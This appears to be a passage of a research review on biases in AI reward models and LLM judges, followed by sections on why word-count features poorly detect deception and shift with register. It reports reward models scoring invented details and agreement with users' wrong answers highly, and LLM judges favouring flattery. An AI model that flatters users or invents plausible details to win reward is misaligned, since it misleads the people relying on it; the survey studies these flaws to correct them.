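Averaged over the features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs. To see whether training could correct this disagreement, Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained the models on new preference pairs. They made these from training pairs in which neither response had the feature, adding it to the rejected response and keeping the label. When the added feature is jargon, its Δφ in the update rule for a simple scorer is negative in every new pair, so the weight on jargon falls.

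| Feature | Models preferred the version with it | People preferred it | Disagreement before retraining | Change after retraining, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | below 45% | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| List structure | 89.5% | about as often | about 15% | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | over 50% | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Flattery | slightly less than people did | about 50% | 40.6% | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
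| Vagueness | about 61% | much less often | over 50% | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

(The figure for disagreement on length is a bound that follows from the other figures and the average.)

If a model's choices about jargon were unrelated to people's, preference rates of 47.5% and 20.9% would produce disagreement in 49% of pairs (0.475 × 0.791 + 0.525 × 0.209). The actual figure was over 50%, so the reward models did no better on jargon than unrelated choices would. The good result for lists is also less impressive than it looks, because two judges who each choose the list 90% of the time, regardless of the case, will disagree only 18% of the time.

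The human labels are noisy too. The agreement rates that Bharadwaj and colleagues report imply that the three annotators were unanimous on only about 16% of the length pairs and 22% of the flattery pairs that had a clear majority. Three people choosing between two answers at random would be unanimous 25% of the time, or somewhat less if they sometimes called a tie. A model can hardly be expected to predict such majorities, so part of the disagreement between models and humans on these two features comes from the annotators. For vagueness the unanimous share was 57%, but those annotators were three of the paper's authors, who had designed the vague answers to be worse. They did the labeling themselves because they judged that the questions, which were about language processing research, needed experts.

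The models' preferences come partly from the chosen and rejected responses in their training data. Annotators chose responses with lists 65.5% of the time, and they chose a response with jargon over one without it 54.4% of the time. In the counterfactual pairs, however, people chose the response with jargon only 20.9% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that jargon stands out more when it is the only difference. Technical words may also often come with technical knowledge in ordinary data, so that annotators were choosing responses for the knowledge rather than the jargon.

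Across all five features, the correlation between having more of the feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models. LLM judges had similar problems, and on flattery they differed from people more than the reward models did. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet preferred the flattering answer in roughly 75–85% of pairs, compared with about half for people.

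Retraining reduced average disagreement from 39.4% to 32.5% and left scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, essentially unchanged. Only the improvements for jargon and vagueness are too large to be easily explained by chance. Disagreement on lists and flattery rose slightly, which Bharadwaj and colleagues call overcorrection because the models had no excess preference for either to begin with. The method can cause this because the new pairs always penalise the feature, which lowers its weight whether or not it was too high.

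### Newer models and the penalty for length

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models: three from the Skywork V2 family, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older one from 2023 based on the language model DeBERTa. To study length, they used GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, because a solution to an arithmetic problem can be made longer and still be correct. A language model solved each problem many times, and they kept one correct solution (171 words on average) and one incorrect solution (184 words). The same model then rewrote the correct solution to be much wordier (477 words on average). If length doesn't matter, a reward model should rank the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often before and after the rewrite.

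| Reward model | Concise correct beats incorrect | Verbose correct beats incorrect | Verbose, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The DeBERTa model has the classic bias toward longer solutions. It can't tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when they are about equally long, but it usually picks the correct one when it is longer. The four newer models do worse when the correct solution is wordy. Fein and colleagues think the two groups that developed these newer models overcorrected, since both curated their training data to remove the preference for length.

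The experiment compares an original with a single rewrite, so it counts any error or change of tone that the rewriter introduced as an effect of length, a weakness that Reber and colleagues' work brings out. The penalty for length is also specific to this kind of pair. On RewardBench 2, a broader benchmark, all four newer models still gave longer responses higher scores overall, with correlations from 0.27 to 0.47. Both results can be true, because longer responses in a mixed collection may be better. The correlation alone would suggest that these models favour length, although on arithmetic they penalise it.

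Hedging produced larger effects. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before some answers and "The answer is" before others, on four sets of questions. They hold that a sound reward model should rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a plain wrong answer last. When only the correct answer was hedged, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. On multiple-choice arithmetic, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the plain wrong answer to the hedged correct one 73.5% of the time. When both answers were wrong, it preferred the plain one more than 99% of the time, although admitting doubt would have been more honest. The one exception was AllenAI's model, which mostly preferred the hedged wrong answer on one of the other question sets.

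The order of the options in a question also affected the scores. In one test, each question listed four possible answers in a sentence, and the researchers moved the correct one from first to last. For Skywork-Llama-8B, this changed accuracy by 24.3 points on arithmetic, by less than 4 points on two other sets and not at all on the fourth. The four newer models tended to favour the first option in the list, while the DeBERTa model tended to favour the last.

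Finally, Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models favour the style of particular language models. For 4,800 responses, they measured how probable each one was under a given language model relative to nine others, and correlated that with the reward model's score. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but all five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.37. This is weaker evidence than the rest because the analysis doesn't control for quality, so text typical of a good language model may score well because it is good.

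### Subtracting a direction

Fein and colleagues also proposed a correction that requires no retraining. Just before a reward model produces its score, it represents the prompt and response as a long list of numbers, h. To find out how h encodes length, they averaged h over the verbose solutions, subtracted its average over the concise ones, and scaled the result to have length 1. This gives a direction, p. The corrected representation is

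h′ = h − α (p · h) p

The product p · h measures how far h extends in the direction p, and the formula subtracts that part. When α = 1, h′ has no component along p. The reward model then computes its score from h′ as usual.

Suppose representations have two numbers instead of thousands, with p = (0.6, 0.8), and a concise answer has h = (3, 1). If the score is the first number plus half of the second, the answer scores 3.5. A padded version lies one unit further along p, at (3.6, 1.8), and scores 4.5. The corrected representation is (1.44, −1.08) for both answers, so both score 0.9. The correction removes the reward for padding, but also for any other property that the model encodes along the same direction.

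The correction for length mostly worked. It closed much of the gap for three of the newer models and barely changed their accuracy on concise answers. Skywork-Llama-8B improved by only about two points. The DeBERTa model's accuracy on verbose answers dropped from 83.7% to 46.6%, which shows that its apparent skill at arithmetic had depended entirely on length. The correction for hedging cut the average penalty from 22.6 points to almost zero. The correction for position helped some models but not others. When Fein and colleagues applied the corrections together, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

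However, the strength α must be chosen carefully. In a further test, each answer ended with a statement of low, medium or high confidence, and the test measured how strongly a reward model's preference for higher confidence correlated with its getting the question right. Full subtraction doubled this correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B, from 0.18 to 0.39, but reduced it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B, whose preference had already tracked correctness fairly well. Subtraction at half strength did not harm Skywork-Llama-8B.

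The five reward models favored a user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time on questions they could otherwise judge correctly. Subtracting a direction for agreement did not reliably correct this, and it also removed agreement with users who were right. With AllenAI's model on arithmetic, agreement with correct users fell from 96.3% to 27.6%, while agreement with incorrect users rose from 75.6% to 88.7%. The representation of the user's suggestion seems to overlap with information that the model needs.

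Sensitivity to a language model's style is also hard to remove by deleting a single direction from h. Fein and colleagues trained a simple classifier to detect each bias from h, removed the direction it used, and trained a second classifier. For length and hedging, the second classifier usually did little better than guessing, so one direction had held most of the information. For style, the first classifier was less accurate, and in some reward models part of the signal remained after the direction was removed.

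Fein and colleagues also tried the length correction in best-of-N sampling, with 64 candidate solutions to each arithmetic problem. Average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of the gain came from the DeBERTa model, while accuracy with the newer models changed by 0.2 points or less. This experiment doesn't show whether corrected scores hold up under stronger optimisation.

### Searching for unlisted biases

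Both audits tested features that the researchers had thought of beforehand. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) instead used language models to propose the features. They tested Skywork-Llama-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 rankings at the time.

The search ran separately on 20 topics, such as everyday how-to questions and requests for political opinions. Several open language models of different sizes answered prompts on the topic, and the reward model scored the answers. Another language model looked at the scored answers and suggested features that might explain the differences in score. For each suggestion, a rewriter added the feature to a batch of answers. The search then measured the average change in score and how often an LLM judge (Claude Sonnet 4.5) preferred the version with the feature. A feature counted as a bias if it raised the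 score but the judge preferred the version without it. The search kept the most promising features, generated variations on them, and repeated the process for five rounds.

On the political topic, this led to a feature that no one would have put on a list:

| Round | Feature | Change in score | Judge preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
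| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

This line of research began with a typo in a single sampled answer. The first two features lowered the score, as they should, but extra spaces raised it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gain of 0.41 turns an even choice into a 60% preference for the triple-spaced text. The effect appeared on most but not all of the conversational topics, and nobody has explained it.

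The search produced 17 candidate biases, from 7 of the 20 topics, and 10 held up for both the reward model and the judge on fresh prompts. Another line of the search found a more serious failure. When users asked about events that had never happened, the reward model scored answers with plausible invented details 2.52 points higher, which corresponds to a 93% preference, although the judge preferred them only 16% of the time. Invented details are content, not form, but the result shows how strongly this reward model rewards answers that sound informed.

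These measurements also compare each original with a single rewrite. To limit side effects of the rewriting, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy instructed the rewriters to change as little as possible and used rewriters from three companies in the final tests. The negative effects in the table also make it unlikely that rewriting alone raises the score. A more basic limit is the use of an LLM judge, because the search cannot find a bias that the judge shares. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 favors flattery as much as the judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, the search would miss a reward model's bias toward flattery. A policy may also never exploit triple spacing, because language models use it so rarely that it might not appear during training.

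*RewardExplainer* (2026) applies a similar idea to another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B. From 50 scored pairs, it extracted six candidate biases, including redundant elaboration, prestigious language and quantified uncertainty. The apparent preference for quantified uncertainty contrasts with the penalty for hedging. Perhaps "I'm 80% confident" sounds more expert than "I'm not entirely sure", though the two findings come from different models.

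Automated search can also find surface features in benchmarks that predict which response is labelled "chosen". *UNMASK* (2026) found such features in five of the six parts of RewardBench 2, mostly length thresholds, list items and formatting marks. In the safety part, every response with a certain kind of apologetic refusal was the chosen one. A reward model could therefore get some of its score on this benchmark by recognising apologies, so an unchanged score after a correction is only partial evidence that the model still judges substance as well as before.

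### What counts as an error

The two audits use different standards. Bharadwaj and colleagues count it as an error when a reward model departs from the human majority. Fein and colleagues want length to make no difference to the score once correctness is fixed, so that wordiness alone can't make a wrong answer win. These standards conflict even on simple cases. People in the first study preferred the shorter of two answers about two-thirds of the time, so a reward model that matched their preferences would penalise length, which the second standard counts as a bias. The majority's preferences also support a large bonus for lists, whereas a reward model indifferent to form would give none.

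The argument for using majority preference as the standard is that a reward model is meant to predict human preference. Most requests have no answer that can be marked right or wrong, and correctness can't determine which of two condolence letters is better. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that most of their tests cover only tasks with checkable answers. But form can mislead a majority. The participants in PRISM perceived longer answers as more factual, and a reward model that had learned the same association would have low miscalibration while still rewarding padding.

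Requiring reward models to ignore form doesn't depend on anyone's taste, but it is too strict as a general rule because form affects how useful an answer is. Most people who ask a grade-school arithmetic question would rather read 171 words than 477, so a reward model that scores the longer answer somewhat lower is not obviously wrong. It is wrong when it prefers an incorrect solution because it is shorter, as AllenAI's model did much more often when the correct solution was wordy.

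That suggests a weaker standard, under which form may decide between equally good answers but may not outweigh a real difference in substance. The size of a bonus or penalty then matters. A list bonus of 0.64 is harmless if correct answers usually lead by 5 points, but in the bicycle example, where A led by only 0.8, it almost erased the difference between good advice and bad. By this standard, the penalties for hedging are still far too large, as are the length penalties in most of the newer models.

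Some of the preferences that audits detect are probably legitimate. Singhal and colleagues, who helped establish length bias, grant that longer output may be more informative. People preferred the list in about nine out of ten of Bharadwaj and colleagues' pairs. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy found that Skywork-Llama-8B showed no preference for lists on a broad mixture of prompts but a strong one on requests for how-to guides, where readers need steps in order. A reward model that treated lists the same way for every prompt would be easier to certify as unbiased but worse at judging quality.

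The value of length may also depend on the reader. The rewriter had instructions to explain each step of the arithmetic solutions thoroughly and add context, so the verbose versions were not pure padding. The extra explanation might help a child who got lost in the short version, though a parent checking homework wouldn't need it.

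## Why counts of linguistic features are noisy evidence

An audit can measure how many points a reward model adds for a list or subtracts for a hedge, but not how well those features indicate the quality of a response. This limitation matters most for scorers built on named features, such as average sentence length or counts of pronouns, hedges or emotion words. Psychologists and computational linguists have long used such counts to infer what a writer feels, believes or conceals, and their results show how reliable a count is for a single text.

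### From words to counts

Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a widely used program, looks up each word of a text in a dictionary that sorts words into categories, then reports the share of words in each category. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) lists "happy" and "grateful" as positive emotion words; "maybe", "if" and "something" as tentative words; and any word of seven letters or more as a "big word". LIWC would score "If the chain squeaks, put something on it" as 25% tentative, because two of its eight words are in that category, although the advice isn't hedged.

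A tagger, a program that uses the surrounding words to label each word as a noun, verb and so on, can correct some of these mistakes. It can usually distinguish the hedge in "you may need more oil" from the month in "the shop reopens in May". But it gives the "may" in "you may keep the rag" the same label as the hedge, even though that "may" expresses permission.

Some LIWC entries match every word that begins with the same letters, regardless of meaning. *Towards a science of human stories* (2017) compares several dictionaries and finds that LIWC scores "dearth", "cheerless" and "laughingstock" as positive, presumably because they begin like "dear", "cheer" and "laugh". It scores "risk-free" and "blameless" as negative. Negation also causes errors. *Psycholinguistic Analyses in Software Engineering Text* (2025) points out that LIWC scores "This is not good" as positive emotion. LIWC would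 also score an ironic "Great, the chain snapped again" as positive.

The Grievance Dictionary is a weighted word list that analysts use to screen online text for warning signs of violence. It covers 22 categories, including threat and desperation. A word list finds much the same evidence in "They threatened us", where the writer reports a threat, and "We condemn these threats", where the writer rejects one. It may find nothing in an implied threat such as "They took everything from me. Tomorrow, they will answer for it." *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) measures how often such errors occur with the Grievance Dictionary.

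In an existing set of 2,000 sentences, half had high dictionary scores and half had scores at or near zero. Human annotators found at least a slight trace of one of the categories in 457 of the 1,000 high-scoring sentences, so more than half were false alarms even by this lenient standard. They also found a trace in 228 of the 1,000 low-scoring sentences. Only 90 high-scoring and 27 low-scoring sentences had a moderate or strong trace.

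Tian and Rizoiu tried to repair the dictionary with a rule that discounts a word if a sign of negation, quotation or condemnation appears within 48 characters. They tested it on sentences drawn at random from Facebook posts, using average precision, which is higher when the true cases rank nearer the top and reaches 1 when they all come first. The rule raised the dictionary's average precision only from 0.214 to 0.231. A neural network given only the sentence reached 0.289, and one also given the rest of the post reached 0.356. The information needed to tell how a word is being used is often in a different sentence, so a rule that checks only neighbouring words misses it.

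Counts from short texts are also noisy, even when every word is in the right category. If 5% of a person's words are "I", "me" or "my", a 90-word text by that person will contain 4.5 of them on average. If each word were an independent draw, the standard deviation would be about 2, so the same person could easily write one text with two of these words and another with seven. Someone whose usual rate is 4% would average 3.6, a difference of less than half the standard deviation. Halving the noise in the measured rate takes a text four times as long.

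The effect can be dramatic in a single sentence. The dictionary score that Tian and Rizoiu use is

score = 1 − exp( −(4 / n) · W )

where n is the number of words and W is the total weight of the matches. One match with a weight of 1 gives a score of 0.39 in a sentence of eight words, above their threshold of 0.30 for a high score, but only 0.10 in a sentence of 40.

### What should give a liar away

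Researchers have tested counts of this kind especially thoroughly on deception, where the property of interest is hidden but an experimenter can set it by telling people to lie. Several psychological theories suggest which words to count. *The Deception Archive as a repository of standardized datasets* (Borgese, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) summarises cognitive load theory, which holds that lying takes more mental effort than telling the truth because the liar has to suppress what happened, construct an alternative and keep it consistent. Deceptive text should therefore be shorter and simpler, with fewer words such as "but" and "except" that draw distinctions. Liars may also distance themselves from what they are saying, which predicts fewer uses of "I" and "my", more of "they", and more hedging. Someone who invents an event also has no memory of it and has a reason to avoid details that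 others could check, so their account should contain fewer sights, sounds, places and times.

The evidence for linguistic cues to deception is inconsistent. *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* (Gröndahl and Asokan, 2019) reviewed studies of deceptive writing in English and found five that link deception to more first-person pronouns and four that link it to fewer. Gröndahl and Asokan suggest that both could be right. A liar who never stayed at a hotel has little first-hand experience to report, but may write "I" more often to sound convincing. This is plausible, but it means a scorer can't assume that more uses of "I" always suggest deception or always suggest honesty. Some cues also reverse between cultures. The paper concludes that there is no evidence of a stylistic trace of deception that holds regardless of what the text is about.

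### Separating belief from fact

In many experiments, deceptive texts differ from honest ones in more than honesty. They may describe events that never happened or products the writer has never used. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, tried to isolate the intention to deceive. They count a text as deceptive if its writer argues for a claim without believing it, whether or not the claim is true. By this definition, someone who thinks camels' humps store water but argues that the humps store fat is being deceptive, even though the claim is true.

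DEFABEL consists of three collections of texts on 30 topics about which people hold different beliefs. For the first collection, German speakers wrote persuasive arguments for statements they had been given, then reported whether they believed each statement. This produced 1,031 texts, 643 of them deceptive. Arguing for a claim can change whether a person believes it, so a report made afterwards may be misleading.

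The second German collection (968 texts) and the English one (804) avoid this problem. Each participant saw ten statements, picked the one they believed most strongly, confirmed the choice and gave their reasons. They then wrote one argument for the statement and one for its opposite, in random order. The instructions said that convincing arguments would earn a bonus and that the texts would appear in a public forum.

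Velutharambath and colleagues measured about 60 features in the English texts and slightly fewer in the German ones, including all the cues described above, and correlated each with honesty. None of the correlations in the three DEFABEL collections was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and the largest were about 0.09. They repeated the analysis on four older English datasets. The table shows six of the features. A positive number means honest texts had more of the feature, and an asterisk marks a significant result.

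| Feature | Moral opinions (2,500 texts) | Opinions and friendship (1,200) | Plans for the week (1,640) | Single sentences (7,168) | DEFABEL, English (804) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of words | 0.25* | 0.22* | 0.11* | −0.02 | −0.09 |
| References to oneself | 0.15* | 0.17* | 0.09* | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| LIWC's "authenticity" score | 0.22* | 0.28* | −0.04 | −0.04* | −0.05 |
| Words about space | −0.05 | 0.07 | −0.10* | 0.01 | 0.01 |
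| Negative sentiment | −0.22* | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.04* | 0.04 |
| Tentative words | 0.06 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The theories predict positive numbers in the first four rows and negative numbers in the last two. The first two columns fit these predictions fairly well, but researchers collected both datasets in much the same way, by asking people to argue for and against their own opinions. In the other columns, the cues weaken, disappear or reverse. For example, when people described their plans for the coming week, the invented plans had more words about space than the real ones. Tentative words had no significant correlation with honesty in any of the five datasets, so these results don't support scoring hedging as a sign of dishonesty.

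The result can also depend on the tool. Velutharambath and colleagues measure verb frequency in two ways, with LIWC's word list and with a tagger. In the descriptions of weekly plans, its correlation with honesty was 0.17 using LIWC and 0.01 using the tagger, probably because LIWC's list includes auxiliaries such as "will" and "is", which the tagger labels separately.

The asterisks mark significance, which depends on the number of texts as well as the strength of the cue. A correlation of 0.04 is significant among 7,168 single sentences, while one of 0.09 is not among 804 arguments. DEFABEL therefore can't show that the cues are completely absent. In the English collection, the 95% interval for the correlation with word count runs from −0.16 to −0.02, which is consistent with a weak relationship. But that relationship would be the opposite of the one cognitive load theory predicts, since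 the deceptive arguments were slightly longer.

Classifiers that combined the features did no better. Velutharambath and colleagues trained four types on part of each dataset and tested them on topics absent from that part. The classifiers' accuracy was 71–74% on the moral opinions but 46–53% on the two newer DEFABEL collections, where guessing would give 50%. A pretrained language model tuned to detect deception from the full text scored 78% on the moral opinions, 72% on the single sentences and 70% on the weekly plans. On the newer DEFABEL collections it scored 55% in German and 53% in English. On the first German collection it labelled every text deceptive. The English test set had only 150 texts, so the true accuracy there could be several points higher or lower.

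Prompting a general language model, as developers do with an LLM judge, did not help either. With a simple prompt, GPT-4o-mini flagged 9% of the deceptive English arguments as deceptive and 16% of the honest ones. The prompt said that the writer's intention mattered more than accuracy, but Velutharambath and colleagues found that the reasons another model, Mistral-7B, gave for its mistakes were often about whether the claims were correct. Larger models were not substantially better. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better if the texts contain usable signs of deception.

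DEFABEL arguably does not test lying. A participant who follows an instruction to argue the other side is closer to a debater than to a fraudster, and has nothing to lose if a reader sees through the argument. Velutharambath and colleagues accept much of this. They limit their conclusion to low-stakes situations, and suggest that the cues vanish because honest and dishonest participants were both writing persuasively. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out cues in a police interview, but it shows that cues that look reliable in one kind of writing can be useless in another, even when both are arguments by ordinary people with little at stake.

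### Classifiers that detect something else

The older datasets may have given good results partly because of how researchers collected them. To build a set of fake and genuine hotel reviews, for instance, researchers paid online workers to write the fakes and copied the genuine reviews from TripAdvisor. The two groups differed in honesty, who wrote them, for what purpose and for which website. A classifier can use any of these differences to separate the groups.

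Soldner, Kleinberg and Johnson (2022), in *Confounds and overestimations in fake review detection*, measured how much this matters. They asked smartphone owners for honest and dishonest reviews of phones they had owned, and asked other people to invent reviews of phones they had never owned. They also collected Amazon reviews by verified buyers and, where possible, matched them to the same phones and ratings. They then trained the same type of classifier on different combinations:

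| How the fake reviews differed from the genuine ones | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Honesty only | 60–70% |
| Honesty and ownership of the phone | 66–74% |
| Honesty and source of the review | 84–87% |
| Honesty, ownership and source | 88% |

The source of the reviews added far more to accuracy than ownership did, even though Soldner and colleagues had removed features that would directly identify the website. Much of the classifier's success came from telling Amazon customers from paid participants, so the 88% alone makes lies about phones seem easier to recognise than they are. But accuracy was still above 50% when honesty was the only difference, so these reviews did contain some evidence of deception.

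The same problem can be harder to spot in real-world data. In *Online Deception Detection Refueled by Real World Data Collection*, Yao, Dai and colleagues (2017) found more than 10,000 probable fake reviews on Amazon by tracing advertisements that offered money for reviews. They report that general features, such as advertising phrases and simple sentence structure, help detect fakes across product types. Sentences in the fakes averaged 17.8 words, compared with 20.9 in the reviews they treated as genuine.

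Classifiers trained and tested on the same kind of product detected fake reviews much better from the plain words of a review than from LIWC categories. The F1 score, which combines the share of fakes found with the share of flagged reviews that are fake, was 84 out of 100 for plain words and 53 for LIWC. But the fakes were all about products from the advertisements, and the genuine reviews were all about other products. Classifiers using plain words could therefore have used clues to the product as well as to the deception, and the product would have been harder to identify from LIWC's broad categories. The labels were also inferred from reviewers' behaviour, since nobody could check what each reviewer believed.

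### The case for combining cues

*A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case that text reveals deception. The researchers reviewed 289 reports from 25 years of research and combined the results of 3,653 classifiers. The average accuracy was 74.4%, adjusted to equal numbers of honest and deceptive texts. People who rely on intuition usually do little better than chance, so Loconte and colleagues regard automated methods as the best available alternative to human judgement.

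Single cues contribute little to this figure. A meta-analysis that Loconte and colleagues cite found that the average dictionary cue differs between honest and deceptive texts by 0.26 standard deviations, which corresponds to 55.2% accuracy. The presence of verifiable details differs by 0.49 standard deviations, which corresponds to 59.7%. Combining several cues could in theory raise accuracy to about 68%.

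The average accuracy of 74.4% probably overstates how well such classifiers detect deception itself. Only 12% of the reports used texts whose truth researchers could verify. In 38%, researchers told participants to lie or tell the truth, but nobody could check whether they complied, and liars often mix true details into a false story. Loconte and colleagues estimate that these unverifiable labels may raise the reported accuracy by 5.7 percentage points. A quarter of the reports used the hotel reviews from the paid workers and TripAdvisor.

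When researchers tested classifiers on a different dataset, accuracy fell by an average of only 4.7 points, which is the strongest evidence in the review that the classifiers learn something general. More varied datasets would make this evidence stronger, because two datasets that both pair paid fake reviews with reviews from a website can share the same artefact. Borgese and colleagues gathered 41 public datasets containing 387,995 statements, more than 95% of them in English. In 30 of the datasets, the main type of deception was outright invention, although everyday lies more often change part of a true account.

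Replacing counted features with more powerful learned representations of meaning was associated with a gain of only 1.5 points. Loconte and colleagues therefore prefer the simpler classifiers for serious uses, because people can check which features led to a decision. They also suggest using software to measure cues and leaving a human to interpret them, rather than classifying the writer automatically.

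### Groups and single texts

A cue can be unmistakable in a study and still nearly useless for judging a particular text. Suppose a feature differs between honest and deceptive texts by 0.2 standard deviations, a little less than the average dictionary cue, and a study has 1,000 texts of each kind. Measured in standard deviations, the random error in the difference between the two averages is

√(1/1000 + 1/1000) = 0.045

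The observed difference of 0.2 is about 4.5 times this error (0.2 / 0.045). Chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 100,000 studies.

The best cut-off for guessing whether a single text is deceptive lies halfway between the two group averages, 0.1 standard deviations from each. If the feature follows a bell curve in both groups, this cut-off classifies Φ(0.1), or 54%, of texts correctly, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Random guessing would get 50%. A study of a million texts would make it more certain that the groups differ, but would leave the 54% unchanged.

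| Difference between the groups, in standard deviations | Single texts classified correctly |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 54% |
| 0.5 | 60% |
| 1.0 | 69% |
| 2.0 | 84% |

Combining features helps if they carry separate information. Ten independent cues of 0.2 standard deviations each combine to 0.2 × √10, or 0.63 standard deviations, which gives an accuracy of 62%. Reaching 69% would take 25 such cues. Real cues overlap, because a longer text also contains more syllables and difficult words, so adding more of them helps less than this calculation suggests.

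Accuracy is also misleading when deception is rare. Suppose a detector catches 70% of deceptive texts and correctly clears 70% of honest ones, and 5% of texts are deceptive. Out of 1,000 texts, the detector flags 35 of the 50 deceptive ones and 285 of the 950 honest ones, so only 35 of its 320 alarms, or about 11%, are correct. For half the alarms to be correct, the detector would have to clear more than 96% of honest texts while still catching 70% of the deceptive ones.

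Experiments with equal numbers of honest and deceptive texts don't show how well a classifier works when one class is much more common. In the data that Loconte and colleagues reviewed, classifiers averaged 83.6% accuracy when nine in ten texts belonged to the same class, while always guessing that class would have been 90% accurate. Test sets can also differ greatly from ordinary text. Tian and Rizoiu found at least a slight trace of one of the grievance categories in nearly half of the sentences selected with the grievance dictionary, but in only 12.9% of those drawn at random.

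A scorer used for training has to compare individual responses. If it compares an honest response with a deceptive one using a feature with a standardized difference of 0.2, it will choose correctly about 56% of the time, so a reward based on that feature would be close to arbitrary for any single response. The same feature may be good enough for a psychologist studying whether liars as a group use fewer first-person pronouns, because everything else that affects pronoun use averages out over thousands of texts.

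If a collection has equal numbers of honest and deceptive texts, and their averages on a feature differ by 0.2 standard deviations, honesty accounts for about 1% of the variation in that feature. The rest comes from the topic, the writer, the length of the text and chance. Scoring thousands of responses during training gives the policy a clearer signal about which wording earns a high score, but doesn't make that wording better evidence of honesty.

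## How register changes what a feature means

Some variation in feature counts looks like noise but is predictable from the situation. A lawyer who writes "It was agreed that payment would be deferred" in a contract may text a friend "I'll pay you back Friday." The two texts belong to different registers, which are varieties of language tied to particular situations. A scorer that puts a fixed value on passives or pronouns will score at least one of them wrongly.

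### Biber's dimensions

In 1988 the linguist Douglas Biber published a method called multidimensional analysis, now a standard way to measure register. In texts from 23 registers, he counted 67 features, including verb tenses, pronouns, contractions, passives, hedges and several kinds of subordinate clause. He then used factor analysis, a statistical technique, to find groups of features that rise and fall together. Texts with many contractions, for instance, also tend to have many first-person pronouns and few nouns. Each group defines a dimension, which Biber named after what its features usually do in a text.

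Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, list six dimensions:

| Dimension | One end | Other end | Features typical of the first end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Involved | Informational | Contractions, first-person pronouns, present tense |
| 2 | Narrative | Non-narrative | Past tense, third-person pronouns |
| 3 | Explicit reference | Reference that depends on the situation | Relative clauses, nominalisations |
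| 4 | Open persuasion | Neutral exposition | Infinitives, "must", "if" clauses |
| 5 | Abstract | Non-abstract | Passives |
| 6 | Elaborated on the spot | Integrated | "That" clauses, "this" and "those" |

The features in the last column come from Biber's loadings. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) reprints them. A loading measures how closely a feature follows a dimension. To place a text on a dimension, an analyst expresses each feature's rate in standard deviations from the average, multiplies it by the loading and adds up the results. On the first dimension, first-person pronouns have a loading of 0.74 and nouns −0.80. If a text is one standard deviation above average in first-person pronouns and one below in nouns, these two features add 0.74 + 0.80 = 1.54 to its score, which moves the text towards the involved end.

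The same rate of a feature can be normal in one register and odd in another. The passive voice in "The chain was cleaned and oil was applied to each link" is ordinary in the methods section of a paper, where readers don't need to know who did the work. If a friend texts "Your chain was cleaned", you may wonder who cleaned it. First-person pronouns are common in text messages and memoirs but rare in statutes. Nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives) let the writer of an abstract compress a process into a few words, as in "Lubrication produced a reduction in noise", but the same sentence would sound absurd in casual conversation.

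### A word list in the wrong register

Finance researchers used to measure the tone of company reports by counting words that the Harvard Dictionary, a general-purpose word list, marks as negative. *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?* (Loughran and McDonald, 2011) tested this practice on a large sample of 10-Ks, the annual reports that US companies file with their regulator, from 1994 to 2008. Almost three-fourths of the words counted as negative typically have no negative meaning in financial text. This figure counts repeated uses of the same word, according to a version of the abstract posted by NDIGI at the University of Notre Dame, so a few common words can account for much of it. That version's examples are "tax", "board", "foreign", "liability" and "vice", which in a 10-K is usually followed by "president".

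Such errors don't average out, because some companies write more about taxes and boards than others. Suppose a report contains 100 words from the list, 25 that convey bad news and 75 that are neutral. The next year the company has the same amount of bad news but uses the neutral words twice as often. The count rises to 175, and the report looks 75% more negative.

Loughran and McDonald made a new list of negative words for finance. In *The Use of Word Lists in Textual Analysis* (2015), they tested another general tool, Diction, and found that about 83% of its optimistic words and 70% of its pessimistic words in 10-Ks were probably misclassified. "Not" and "no" alone made up over 45% of the pessimistic count. Even a list designed for one register can go out of date. According to *The Effects of Sentiment Evolution in Financial Texts*, the words on Loughran and McDonald's negative list have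 become less negative over time in annual reports.

### One weight for two registers

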